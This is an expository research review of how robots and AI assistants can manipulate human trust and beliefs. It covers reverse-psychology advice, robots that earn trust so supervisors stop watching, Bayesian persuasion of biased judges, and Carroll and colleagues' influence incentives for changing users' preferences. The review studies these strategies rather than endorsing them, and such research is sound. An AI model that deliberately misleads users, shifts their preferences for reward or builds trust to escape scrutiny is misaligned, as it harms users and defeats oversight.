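### The results of the simulated missions

Guo and colleagues ran 10,000 missions in each condition, with trust starting at either 0.67 or 0.33. The table shows the average results for a robot with accurate sensors. The scores count losses, so a score closer to zero is better.

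| Robot's reward | Robot assumes that distrustful people | Distrustful people actually | Score, starting at 0.67 | Score, starting at 0.33 | Final trust, starting at 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission only | do the opposite | do the opposite | −798 | −768 | 0.22 |
| Mission only | do the opposite | ignore advice | −716 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Mission only | ignore advice | do the opposite | −801 | −878 | 0.48 |
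| Mission only | ignore advice | ignore advice | −700 | −711 | 0.48 |
| Mission plus trust bonus | do the opposite | do the opposite | −801 | −833 | 0.35 |
| Mission plus trust bonus | do the opposite | ignore advice | −698 | −763 | 0.35 |

When people did the opposite and the robot planned for it, the team scored −768 from low trust and −798 from high trust. Apart from the two-to-one ratio, this version of the simulation is symmetrical, so the robot would face the same problem if α were swapped with β and good advice with bad. The 30-point gap therefore measures how much the uneven trust rule is worth to the robot. The gap is too large to be chance, since the averages have standard errors below 1.5 points, but it is smaller than the 44 points the team loses by wearing the gear once unnecessarily.

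Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to speed, because the robot can reach a useful level of distrust sooner than a useful level of trust. But the low end is also a better place for the robot to be. The probability of a threat is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%, so even a robot that knows it exactly can give correct advice only about 75% of the time. According to Guo and Yang's analysis, trust in a robot that is right a fraction r of the time eventually settles at

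10r / (10r + 20(1 − r)).

Trust in a robot that is right 75% of the time settles at 0.60. A robot that always gives the opposite advice is right 25% of the time, and trust in it settles at 0.14. A contrary person, who does the opposite of advice they distrust, would produce the first robot's intended outcome 60% of the time and the second's 86% of the time. The honest robot keeps losing trust through unavoidable mistakes, so the uneven rule limits how high trust can go as well as how fast it gets there.

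The robot's assumption about how people respond to advice they distrust matters more than the uneven rule. Starting from low trust, the manipulative policy scored 110 points more than the honest one when people did the opposite of what the robot advised, but 98 points less when they ignored the advice. People who ignored distrusted advice also did better overall than people who did the opposite, even when the robot predicted both responses correctly.

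### A bonus for earning trust

To prevent the manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a trust-seeking reward, a bonus the robot receives whenever its advice turns out to be right. At site k the bonus is 80/(1 + e^(0.5k)), which is about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the fifteenth. When several sites remained, the robot now gave good advice at most levels of trust, including some slightly below neutral.

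When trust started high, the bonus barely lowered the score, from −798 to −801. When trust started low, at 0.33, the bonus lowered the score from −768 to −833 and raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35. The bonus therefore mostly kept trust from falling and did little to rebuild it.

At the last site, the robot again gave bad advice to people with low trust. There were no later sites where higher trust could be useful, and the bonus had almost vanished. If the robot is certain of a threat there and trust is t, bad advice gains 49(1 − 2t) points. A bonus of 30 would outweigh that gain whenever trust is above about 0.19, but a bonus of 0.04 does so only when trust is almost 0.5 or higher. Guo and colleagues made the bonus shrink so that the robot would build trust early and concentrate on the mission later, but this leaves the person unprotected from bad advice at the end.

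Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced this bonus with one based on changes in the total of good experiences, α. Most of the terms cancel when added up over a mission, so the total bonus depends only on the starting and ending values of α. This allowed them to prove that the mission reward the robot gives up stays below a limit the designer can set. With the limit at zero, the robot manipulated people as before. As the limit rose to 30 and then 300 points, it gave good advice over a wider range of trust levels. Like the earlier bonus, this one makes high trust more rewarding without changing how easily trust is lost.

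### Whether people do the opposite

The evidence for the reverse-psychology model is thin. Guo and colleagues support it with a single psychology study of people using reverse psychology on each other. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) makes a similar assumption in a second simulation, where a robot advises a player in the card game Cheat on when to accuse an opponent of cheating. The robot learned from 8,000 games between simulated players, and when it was rewarded for the team's results, it used reverse psychology on teammates with low trust. Successes and failures had equal weight in this simulation, so a robot can learn to give reversed advice even without an asymmetry in trust, as long as distrustful people tend to do the opposite of what it says.

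Real people seem more likely to ignore advice they distrust than to do the opposite. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) gave 24 students a similar search task with 40 sites per mission. When the robot did not adapt to their priorities, the students' trust averaged 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they still chose the recommended action about 28 times out of 40. The reverse-psychology model predicts about 17. If the students had ignored advice they distrusted, and their own judgement had agreed with the robot half the time, they would have chosen the recommended action about 28 times. The one-half is a guess, so the close match may be luck, but the reverse-psychology prediction is still much too low. The students could also see the estimated danger, which made it easy to decide without the robot. Someone who had no other information,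 or who suspected the adviser of hostility, might be more inclined to do the opposite.

The disuse model removes the incentive to manipulate only if the robot and the person have the same priorities, as Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) noted in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, which used a version of the model with 12 students. A robot that puts speed first may still benefit from changing how much a person who puts safety first trusts it.

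An earlier experiment used the reverse-psychology model with real people. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 simulated houses with a drone whose planner assumed they would do the opposite of what it recommended when they distrusted it. The drone also received a bonus for gaining trust, so the experiment could not show whether it would have driven trust down without one. The trust rule predicted people's ratings with a typical error of 0.13. It worked best for people whose trust followed the drone's performance. A second group's trust swung rapidly, and a third group distrusted the drone almost throughout. A planner that applied one rule to everybody would therefore often misjudge how much trust the drone would lose after a failure.

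More recent studies also suggest that trust depends on its starting level and on the robot's manner. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used data from 16 people and estimated a 94% chance that a person began the task with low trust, possibly because the robot had failed several times in the practice rounds. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that people gave a more responsive robot trust scores about 16 points higher on one questionnaire and 14 points higher on another. If a robot can gain trust through its manner as well as its performance, trust may rise faster than it would under a rule based only on successes and failures.

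### Robots that plan around real people's trust

Other robots that plan around trust, without assuming that people do the opposite, often raise it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) tested a robot that cleared a table while a person watched and could step in, with 201 participants online and 20 in person. A myopic robot reached first for the wine glass, which was worth the most points, and people with little trust in it tended to intervene. The robot that planned around trust moved three plastic bottles first to build trust and then went for the glass, and people intervened significantly less often.

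The best plan changed when Chen and colleagues considered a robot that was likely to drop the glass. Clearing the glass earned 3 points, breaking it lost 9, and an intervention earned nothing, so the person should step in if the chance of breakage was above 25%. For an overly trusting person, the planner had the robot fail with the bottles on purpose, at a loss of 1 point per bottle, so that the person would then take over the glass. Lowering the person's trust benefited them, although it misled them about the robot's ability with bottles. The same planner raises or lowers trust depending on which leads to the better result.

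A robot can also benefit from high trust because people stop checking its work. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, modelled a supervisor who can either watch a robot or do something else. Their planner follows the route the supervisor expects while trust is low, and switches to more efficient, unexpected routes once trust is high and the supervisor rarely looks. They recruited 79 people and excluded those who had watched in three rounds or fewer. In the last round, trust averaged 0.74 for this robot and 0.39 for one that always took the most efficient route. The planner built trust, even though trust is slower to gain than to lose, because it needed trust to use the efficient routes later. The unexpected routes in this experiment were sound, but a robot with worse plans or different goals would have the same reason to build trust before acting on them. Losey and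 Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, similarly found that robots which model people as trusting exploit that trust to pursue their own objectives more efficiently.

Preserving a robot's influence over people can also reduce their trust in it. A driver who thinks a self-driving car is timid may refuse to let it merge. Some earlier controllers prevented this by driving unpredictably, which preserved the car's influence over other drivers but made people trust it less. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that tracks how assertive the driver thinks the car is and plans its movements to shape that belief. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how it weighs influence against trust. In tests in simulation, with human participants and on real vehicles, it performed about as well as the unpredictable controllers,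 and the participants trusted it significantly more. The controller's model of how the driver's belief drifts does not assume that this belief moves more easily in one direction than the other. The results therefore show that planning around people's beliefs can work on real vehicles in staged, repeated merges, but they provide no evidence about whether such a planner would favor one direction if beliefs moved unevenly.

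## A persuader facing a listener who updates unevenly

The simulated robot changed people's trust through its record of good and bad advice. A persuader can also change beliefs by choosing which evidence to produce. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents the standard model, in which a sender wants a listener to take a certain action. Before learning the facts, the sender commits to a rule for revealing evidence, such as a particular laboratory test, and must report the result truthfully whatever it is. The listener knows the rule and what the sender wants, and updates exactly by Bayes' theorem. The sender can still gain by choosing which test to run.

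### The courtroom example

A judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and convicts if the chance reaches 50%. Without evidence the judge acquits everybody, and with a perfect test the judge would convict 30% of defendants. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible does better with a flawed test that every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent defendants fail. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones fail it. A failed test therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

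No test can do better for the prosecutor, because a correct updater's beliefs after the evidence must average out to the belief before it. Here the judge convicts 60% of defendants with a belief in their guilt of 0.5, exactly the cut-off, and acquits the other 40% with a belief of 0, certain that they are innocent. The average is 0.3, and convicting more than 60% would push it higher.

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems with a graph of the sender's payoff against the listener's belief. The height of a string stretched over the top of the graph is the best payoff available from each starting belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more, so the string rises in a straight line from a payoff of 0 at a belief of 0 to a payoff of 1 at a belief of 0.5. From a starting belief of 0.3, the prosecutor's best payoff is therefore 0.6.

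A defender can do equally well in the mirror-image case, where the judge initially sees a 70% chance of guilt and will convict without further evidence. Of every 100 people, the defender's best test clears all 30 who are innocent and 30 of the 70 who are guilty. The judge acquits these 60 and convicts the other 40.

### A judge who moves further towards guilt

Now suppose the judge moves 1.25 times the correct step when evidence points towards guilt and 0.8 times when it points towards innocence. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern resembles the experiments in which people needed less evidence to decide that somebody had become worse than that somebody had become better.

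The prosecutor needs to raise the judge's belief in guilt by 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.5. Since the judge's belief moves 25% more than it should, evidence that should raise it by 0.2/1.25 = 0.16 is enough. A failed test therefore needs to imply only a 46% chance of guilt, and the prosecutor can obtain a conviction with probability 0.3/0.46, or about 0.65. In every 100 cases, the test now implicates about 35 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones.

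The defender has to lower the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty from 0.7 to 0.5. The judge now moves only 80% as far as the evidence warrants, so the evidence must justify a drop of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, to 0.45. Acquitted defendants must therefore have at least a 55% chance of being innocent. Only 30% of all defendants are innocent, so the defender can obtain an acquittal with probability 0.3/0.55, or about 0.55.

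The judge's bias would affect which verdict a persuader argues for only if the persuader could profit from either one. A law firm that could take either of these two cases would choose the prosecution unless an acquittal paid about 1.2 times as much as a conviction.

With a single test, each lawyer's result depends only on how far the judge's belief moves in the direction that lawyer wants. A judge who moved 1.25 times the correct step in both directions would give both lawyers a 65% success rate. The prosecutor's extra five percentage points therefore come from the judge's over-reaction to incriminating evidence, not from the weak response to exonerating evidence.

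### When persuasion makes the judge less accurate

With no evidence, the judge in the prosecutor's case acquits everybody and is right 70% of the time. Given the prosecutor's best test, a judge who updates correctly convicts 30 guilty and 30 innocent people out of 100 and acquits the other 40, who are all innocent. This judge is also right 70% of the time, so the evidence benefits only the prosecutor. A judge who updates unevenly convicts all 30 guilty people but acquits only about 35 innocent ones, and is right 65% of the time, which is worse than ignoring the evidence.

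The table extends the calculation to other multipliers. If k is the judge's multiplier for steps towards guilt, the prosecutor needs evidence that raises the correct probability of guilt to 0.3 + 0.2/k.

| Multiplier towards guilt, k | Correct probability of guilt needed to convict | Chance of conviction | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No evidence is enough | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
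| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 1.25 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Moderate stubbornness helps the judge because it forces the prosecutor to use a better test. When k is just above 0.29, the prosecutor has to provide evidence close to proof, and the judge is almost always right. When k is below 0.29, even proof would not secure a conviction, so the prosecutor has no reason to provide it.

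Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* that persuasion cannot leave a listener with a "linear" bias worse off on average than no persuasion. They define this listener's belief as a weighted average of the starting belief and the correct new one, so the listener always moves a fixed fraction k, between 0 and 1, of the way to the correct belief. The listener can under-react or update correctly, but cannot over-react, and reacts equally strongly in both directions.

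The guarantee holds because an under-reacting listener stops short of the correct belief. If a belief partway there already justifies conviction, the correct belief justifies it even more strongly, so every change of mind is sound. A judge with k = 1.25 overshoots, and can reach 0.5 when the correct belief is only 0.46 and acquittal is still the better decision. One step of the proof requires (1 − k)/k to be at least zero, and at k = 1.25 it is −0.2.

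The same reasoning applies to an uneven judge whose two multipliers are both at most 1, as long as the judge updates only once before deciding. With one piece of evidence, then, unevenness can do harm only if the judge over-reacts in at least one direction.

### Which biases the standard method can handle

These calculations work because the judge's new belief depends only on the starting belief and the correct new one. De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, call this a systematic distortion and show that the string method still works for any such bias. For each correct belief, the graph has to show the sender's payoff after the listener distorts that belief. With the uneven judge, the prosecutor's payoff jumps at a correct belief of 0.46 instead of 0.5.

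Many familiar biases qualify, including under-reaction, some forms of wishful thinking, and base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to how likely something was before the new evidence). In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) studied a related family of rules that allows over-reaction to some news and under-reaction to other news. They found that distortions of the starting belief do not change the general form of the best evidence rule, but distortions of the evidence can change it drastically.

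Correlation neglect, in which people treat copies of one piece of evidence as independent, does not qualify. Suppose the prosecutor reports one test result through five witnesses and the judge counts it as five separate results. The judge would then convict everyone who fails a test that all guilty and 84% of innocent defendants fail, which amounts to 89% of defendants. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof that a sender who can add enough copies can get close to any outcome they want.

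But a biased listener isn't always easier to exploit. De Clippel and Zhang proved that for most systematic distortions, neither a biased listener nor a correct updater is always better for the sender. In their example, an employee hopes to run a new project and gathers evidence about it, but the manager will give it to a colleague if the evidence looks too good. The employee's expected payoff is 0.25 with a manager who updates correctly and 0.30 with one who slightly under-reacts, because the employee can then reveal more good news without losing the project. They also found that a customer can gain from a bias against a product, because the seller must then recommend it only to people it suits better. The same effect makes the moderately stubborn judge more accurate.

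### Revealing evidence in stages

A listener who updates correctly reaches the same final belief whether the evidence arrives all at once or in stages, so the sender gains nothing by splitting it. A biased listener may reach a different one. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2026) studied listeners who never become completely certain but who approach the correct belief if they see the same evidence often enough. They proved that in cases with two possible actions, such as the prosecutor's, stages help the sender exactly when no single test can move the listener's belief in the same direction whatever the result.

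The prosecutor gains partly because he can try again after a test clears a defendant. A correct updater's belief in guilt would fall to 0, and no later test could raise it, but the uneven judge's belief falls only to 0.06. The prosecutor can then order another test, which all guilty people and about 9% of innocent people would fail. A failure should raise the judge's belief from 0.06 to 0.41, but this judge overreacts and raises it to 0.50. The overall conviction rate rises from 65% to 68%. The prosecutor reports every result honestly, but knows that all the additional people convicted are innocent.

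The uneven judge falls outside Azrieli and Das's theorem, because strong evidence can make this judge completely certain of guilt. But a direct calculation shows that stages can be far more powerful than one extra test. Suppose the prosecutor orders a long series of weak tests, each of which should move the judge's belief up or down by one percentage point with equal probability. The judge instead moves up by 1.25 points or down by 0.8. An innocent defendant gets an incriminating result slightly less than half the time, about 49%, so the judge's belief changes on average by

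0.49 × 1.25 − 0.51 × 0.8 ≈ 0.2 points per test.

After about 100 tests, the judge's belief in guilt has typically drifted from 30% to 50%, and the prosecutor stops. If the series can continue as long as needed, with smaller steps whenever the belief gets close to zero, the judge ends up convicting almost everyone and is right only 30% of the time. The defender cannot do the same, because the belief always drifts towards guilt.

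In the long series, unlike in the single test, the prosecutor exploits the unevenness itself. A judge who updated by the correct amount towards guilt but by only 0.64 times the correct amount towards innocence would drift in the same way, without ever over-reacting. Pan and colleagues' guarantee would not protect this judge, because it covers one update per decision. A persuader who plans over many steps can therefore gain much more from uneven updating than one who gets a single attempt.

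The long series works only if the judge updates after every result, forgets how the belief came about, and updates as unevenly on tiny pieces of evidence as on large ones. The last condition may not hold, since Rozin and Royzman cite work in which negativity bias disappeared when the good and the bad were weak. A judge who waited for all the results and combined them correctly before making one uneven update would also avoid the drift.

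Judges who combine evidence as it arrives are safe from this kind of exploitation only under certain rules. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) showed that, under mild conditions, timing makes no difference to the sender in any situation if and only if the listener's rule is "divisible", meaning that the listener reaches the same belief whether the evidence arrives together or in pieces. One divisible rule exaggerates all evidence by raising its odds to a fixed power. This makes a single test more persuasive but gives the prosecutor no reason to use several.

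Because base-rate neglect is not divisible, Kobayashi's prosecutor can gain from reporting in stages, even when the first report contains no information. Suppose the judge replaces the prior odds of guilt with their square root at each update. An empty report then raises a belief of 0.30 (odds of 3 to 7) to about 0.40. A single test yields a conviction rate of at most 76%, while an empty report followed by a test yields 87%. In the courtroom case, Kobayashi found no gain from reporting in stages when the judge gives the prior its proper weight or too much.

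### Commitment and learning the bias

All these results assume that the sender sticks to an announced rule. If the prosecutor could repeat the test in secret and report only failures, a sensible judge would give a reported failure much less weight. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in the working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, suggest that commitment is realistic when the law requires a prosecutor to report every test and its result, or when a company holds a public taste test against a rival. Software follows a rule set in advance, but its users rarely know the rule, so they can't judge its messages the way the listener in the model does. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender can design any test.

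The sender must also know the listener's bias, and a small mistake about it can make persuasion fail. If the prosecutor aims for a correct belief of 0.50 with the judge whose multiplier is 1.25, the conviction rate is 60% instead of 65%. Aiming for 0.45, just below the cut-off of 0.46, produces no convictions. De Clippel and Zhang therefore suggest that a prosecutor who is unsure of the judge's reasoning should aim somewhat higher than necessary and accept fewer convictions.

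A sender who faces the same listener repeatedly can learn the bias from the listener's decisions alone. Pan and colleagues have AI platforms and assistants in mind, such as an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud and observes whether they ship the order anyway. In their method, the sender starts with stronger evidence than necessary and weakens it in small steps until the listener stops complying. This places the cut-off within a narrow range, which the sender then searches in much finer steps. Most attempts still succeed, because the sender approaches the cut-off from the side where the listener complies.

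The sender's loss from having to learn the bias is the total payoff it misses over T rounds, compared with a sender who knew the bias from the start. With the paper's method, this loss grows no faster than log log T, and the paper proves that no method can do better in general. An ordinary search that repeatedly halves the range of possible biases has a bound proportional to log T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles log T but raises log log T by only about a third.

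Their proof covers only listeners who under-react or update correctly. It also assumes that the listener's bias stays fixed and that the sender sees the listener's decisions without error. For a single test, though, the prosecutor only needs to find the judge's cut-off, so a similar search should also work on an over-reacting judge if it continues below 0.5. The prosecutor would not need a theory of negativity bias or a measurement of how the judge responds to exonerating evidence.

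Whether such learning harms the listener depends on the bias. A prosecutor who wrongly believes that the judge updates correctly will design a test to raise the judge's belief in guilt to 0.50. With a multiplier of 1.25, the judge is then right 70% of the time, and a prosecutor who discovers the bias can lower this to 65%. With a multiplier of 0.8, the same test moves the judge only to 0.46, and the judge acquits everyone. A prosecutor who discovers this bias has to provide stronger evidence, which raises the judge's accuracy from 70% to 75%. But Pan and colleagues give an example with three possible actions in which an under-reacting listener does worse when the sender knows the bias.

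## An assistant that can change what its user wants

An assistant is supposed to satisfy its user, so its reward depends on the user's opinion of what it does, and it may be able to change that opinion. The prosecutor, by contrast, wanted a conviction whatever the judge thought. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper defining influence incentives begins with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its designers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may raise that satisfaction more than encouraging good habits. Alice would then eat badly and feel content, which would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

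### A reward function that can change

AI researchers usually describe a planning problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible states of the world, the system's possible actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that gives every step a number. Carroll and colleagues add the states that the person can be in. Their dynamic-reward MDP is

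M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩,

where S is the set of world states, Θ the set of the person's "cognitive states" and A the set of actions. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to that step. A cognitive state includes anything that affects these scores, such as beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

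A person in one cognitive state can also score what happens to them in another, as when someone sober disapproves of what they would enjoy drunk. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the scores of every state the person could reach. In that case, the designer has to choose an objective U(ξ), which scores a whole history ξ of actions, world states and cognitive states. Writing a single reward function that treats the person's state as part of the world doesn't avoid this choice, because the designer still has to decide which state's scores the function contains.

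The formal definition of an influence incentive compares two sequences of cognitive states. Let ξ^θ = (θ₀, …, θ_{H−1}) be the person's states over a horizon of H steps, and let π_noop be the policy of always doing nothing. A policy π influences the person if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop),

which means that it changes the probability of at least one sequence. As before, an influence incentive exists if every best policy does this.

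A system can have an influence incentive without benefiting from changing the person. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards only random behaviour. If random actions happen to alter the person, there is an influence incentive, although the change adds nothing to the reward. Definitions that use causal diagrams would class this as a side effect.

To plan around a person's uneven responses, a system would also need to know the transition rule. Carroll and colleagues assume the system knows it, and suggest that a real system could learn it from many users if people in the same cognitive state change in the same way. In the drone experiment, some people's trust followed the drone's performance while other people's swung rapidly, so assuming that people change in the same way could be a rough approximation.

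### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Showing them puts him in an "influenced" state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 in his natural state and +100 in his influenced state. Suppose that in his natural state he gives a score of 0 when the system does nothing.

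The system's objective is the real-time reward, which adds up the scores that Bob gives at each step in whatever state he is then in:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

Bob starts in his natural state, so the first push earns −100 and each later one earns +100. A policy of always pushing earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

Over a horizon of one step, the system loses 100 by pushing Bob. Over two steps it breaks even, so doing nothing is just as good and there is no influence incentive. Over three steps it gains 100, and over ten it gains 800. At every horizon longer than two steps, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

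Bob's attitude takes one step to change in either direction, but he needs a push to move towards conspiracy theories and returns to his natural state without one. The planner still pushes him towards conspiracy theories because he gives higher scores once influenced. The example therefore shows the effect of a difference in reward, not of a response asymmetry.

The system must keep pushing Bob to keep him influenced, but it loses no reward by doing so because influenced Bob likes being pushed. If he instead returned to his natural state after one influenced step, whatever the system did, each push would earn −100 and the next step +100, and the two would cancel out. If he stayed influenced for two steps, each three-step cycle would earn 100, or about 33 per step. Whether a planner influences Bob can therefore depend on how long the change lasts.

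Carroll and colleagues describe a similar incentive in Overcooked, a game in which players prepare soup together. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures how much a player prefers putting onions into pots to delivering plates of soup. Handling an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0. These updates are symmetric, but every soup takes three onions and only one plate. Players get a bonus of up to one point each time they do a task they enjoy, so someone who loves handling onions can earn 3 bonus points per soup, while someone who loves delivering plates can earn only 1. A robot that maximizes real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until a player who preferred delivering soup starts handling onions and comes to like it.

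### A permanent change and a long enough horizon

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a general condition under which influence becomes the best policy. It covers finite problems without chance events, in which the person has two possible cognitive states, θ₀ at the start and θ_Δ after the change. The system can cause the change by taking a particular action in a world state it can reach, and the change is permanent.

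Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step in the long run, when the system follows policy π from world state s and cognitive state θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) U_RT(first h steps), as h → ∞.

Let s′ be the world state immediately after the change, and Π₀ the set of policies that never cause it. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_Δ) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε, with the maximum taken over all π₀ in Π₀,

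for some positive ε, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In other words, if the system can earn a higher long-run average after changing the person than it ever could without doing so, a planner that looks far enough ahead will make the change.

The proof constructs a policy that takes the quickest route to the change and then follows π. The number of steps before the change is fixed, so their share of the average shrinks toward zero as the horizon grows. The policy's lead over any policy in Π₀ eventually grows by at least ε per step on average. Because the problem is finite, some horizon is long enough for this policy to beat every policy in Π₀.

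This condition ignores how many points the system loses by making the change. If the system loses 10,000 points and then gains 1 point per step, the theorem applies, but the system needs more than 10,000 steps to gain back more than it lost. At one step a day, that is over 27 years. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular recommender or chatbot has an influence incentive over its actual horizon.

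The theorem also covers only one possible change, so it doesn't show which of two directions a planner would choose. As on the ladder, a planner with a short horizon would choose based on how hard each change is to make, and one with a long horizon would choose mainly based on the reward at each destination.

The theorem assumes that the person can never change back, which is an extreme persistence asymmetry. The system only has to make the change once to benefit from it indefinitely. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he reverts whenever the system does nothing. Influencing him still increases the system's reward, but only because the actions that keep him influenced also earn that reward. If maintaining a change loses more reward than the change earns, maintaining it isn't worthwhile over any horizon.

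### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers had disagreed about whether to make systems more or less myopic. Some recommended myopia to protect against influence, while others gave examples of systems with a one-step horizon that still influence people. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects.

- A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. A system that trains on one step at a time can't discover a way of changing somebody that takes ten.
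- It gives the system more time to recover the cost of a change, as in Bob's case.
- It makes delayed costs count. This can remove an incentive that a shorter horizon creates.

Clickbait illustrates the last effect, because the loss of trust it causes falls outside a one-step horizon. With a longer horizon, the best policy is to show ordinary news until the final step and then clickbait, because no later steps remain for the loss of trust to affect. The simulated robot gave bad advice at its last site for the same reason. A recommender that replans at every step, always looking at least two steps ahead, never reaches a final step and keeps showing news.

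YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for a recommender to learn to instill addictive habits in users. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical case and leave open whether real recommenders learn such strategies.

An influence incentive can also appear at medium horizons and disappear at long ones. In another of the paper's examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step, while influencing the person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, dropping by a point each step. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points in total and doing nothing earns 5. Over ten steps, the totals are 24 and 10, and over 16 steps they are 15 and 16. A designer who lengthens the horizon could therefore create the incentive or remove it.

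### Eight answers to the question of whose scores count

Since no horizon is safe in every case, Carroll and colleagues also compare eight objectives, each with a different rule for whose scores count. For their examples, they chose numbers that a person might plausibly give when asked to rate each possibility. The examples show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

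| Objective | Whose scores count | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Converts him if the horizon is longer than two steps | Favours states in which people give high scores |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, applied to every step | Converts him, even with a one-step horizon | Gives no weight to his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start, applied to every step | Leaves him alone if he starts natural, but keeps him influenced if he starts that way | Locks in whatever he wanted at the start |
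| Natural-shifts reward | Those Bob would have had at each step without the system | Leaves him alone | Can still push people into lives they come to hate |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, with a ban on changing his natural course | Leaves him alone | Rules out helpful change too |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone if he is natural, but keeps him influenced if he is not | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
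| Privileged reward | Those of one version of Bob that the designer selects | Depends on the version | Requires the designer to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version of Bob | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Real-time reward can be a poor guide even when all versions of the person prefer the same action. In one example, a person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence moves them into a state where they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions prefer inaction, but over ten steps inaction yields a total reward of 50, while the highest-scoring policy yields 185 because it moves the person into the state where they score both actions higher. A system rewarded with star ratings would have the same incentive to turn harsh critics into generous ones.

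A defender of real-time reward could reply that if becoming a conspiracy theorist were so bad, natural Bob would score it much lower than −100. Over ten steps, the nine later pushes earn a total of 900, so he could prevent his conversion by scoring the first push below −900. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, natural Bob could lower his again, and this could continue forever. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers and economists dispute.

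Final reward gives the system even more freedom. Even with a single step, the influenced Bob scores the push at +100, so the system has no initial loss to recover. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to one interpretation of how companies train chatbots on human ratings, in which a person judges a response only after reading all of it.

Under initial reward, the system gains nothing from changing the scores it will receive, but it can still gain from preventing or reversing changes in the user's preferences. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and later loses interest, the best policy is to convert him again. In the cooking game, a robot that counts only the player's initial love of plates has an incentive to stop the player from trying onions. A therapy chatbot that learned the preferences of a patient with unhealthy patterns of thought might encourage those patterns, even if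 the patient would have come to question them. Asking again later may not help, because a converted Bob would ask to stay converted. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole populations, where a system that aligns with one fixed set of values can fail to keep up as society changes.

Initial reward can also push people away from what they first wanted. In the paper's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. With an assistant's encouragement he becomes one, hates it and scores his new life at −10 per step. By his original scores, the best policy is to keep encouraging him forever. Natural-shifts reward and myopic reward lead to the same policy. Under natural-shifts reward, permanent clickbait is also the best policy, because the scores used are those of a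 user who never became disillusioned.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. A policy π passes its first test, "unambiguous desirability", if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

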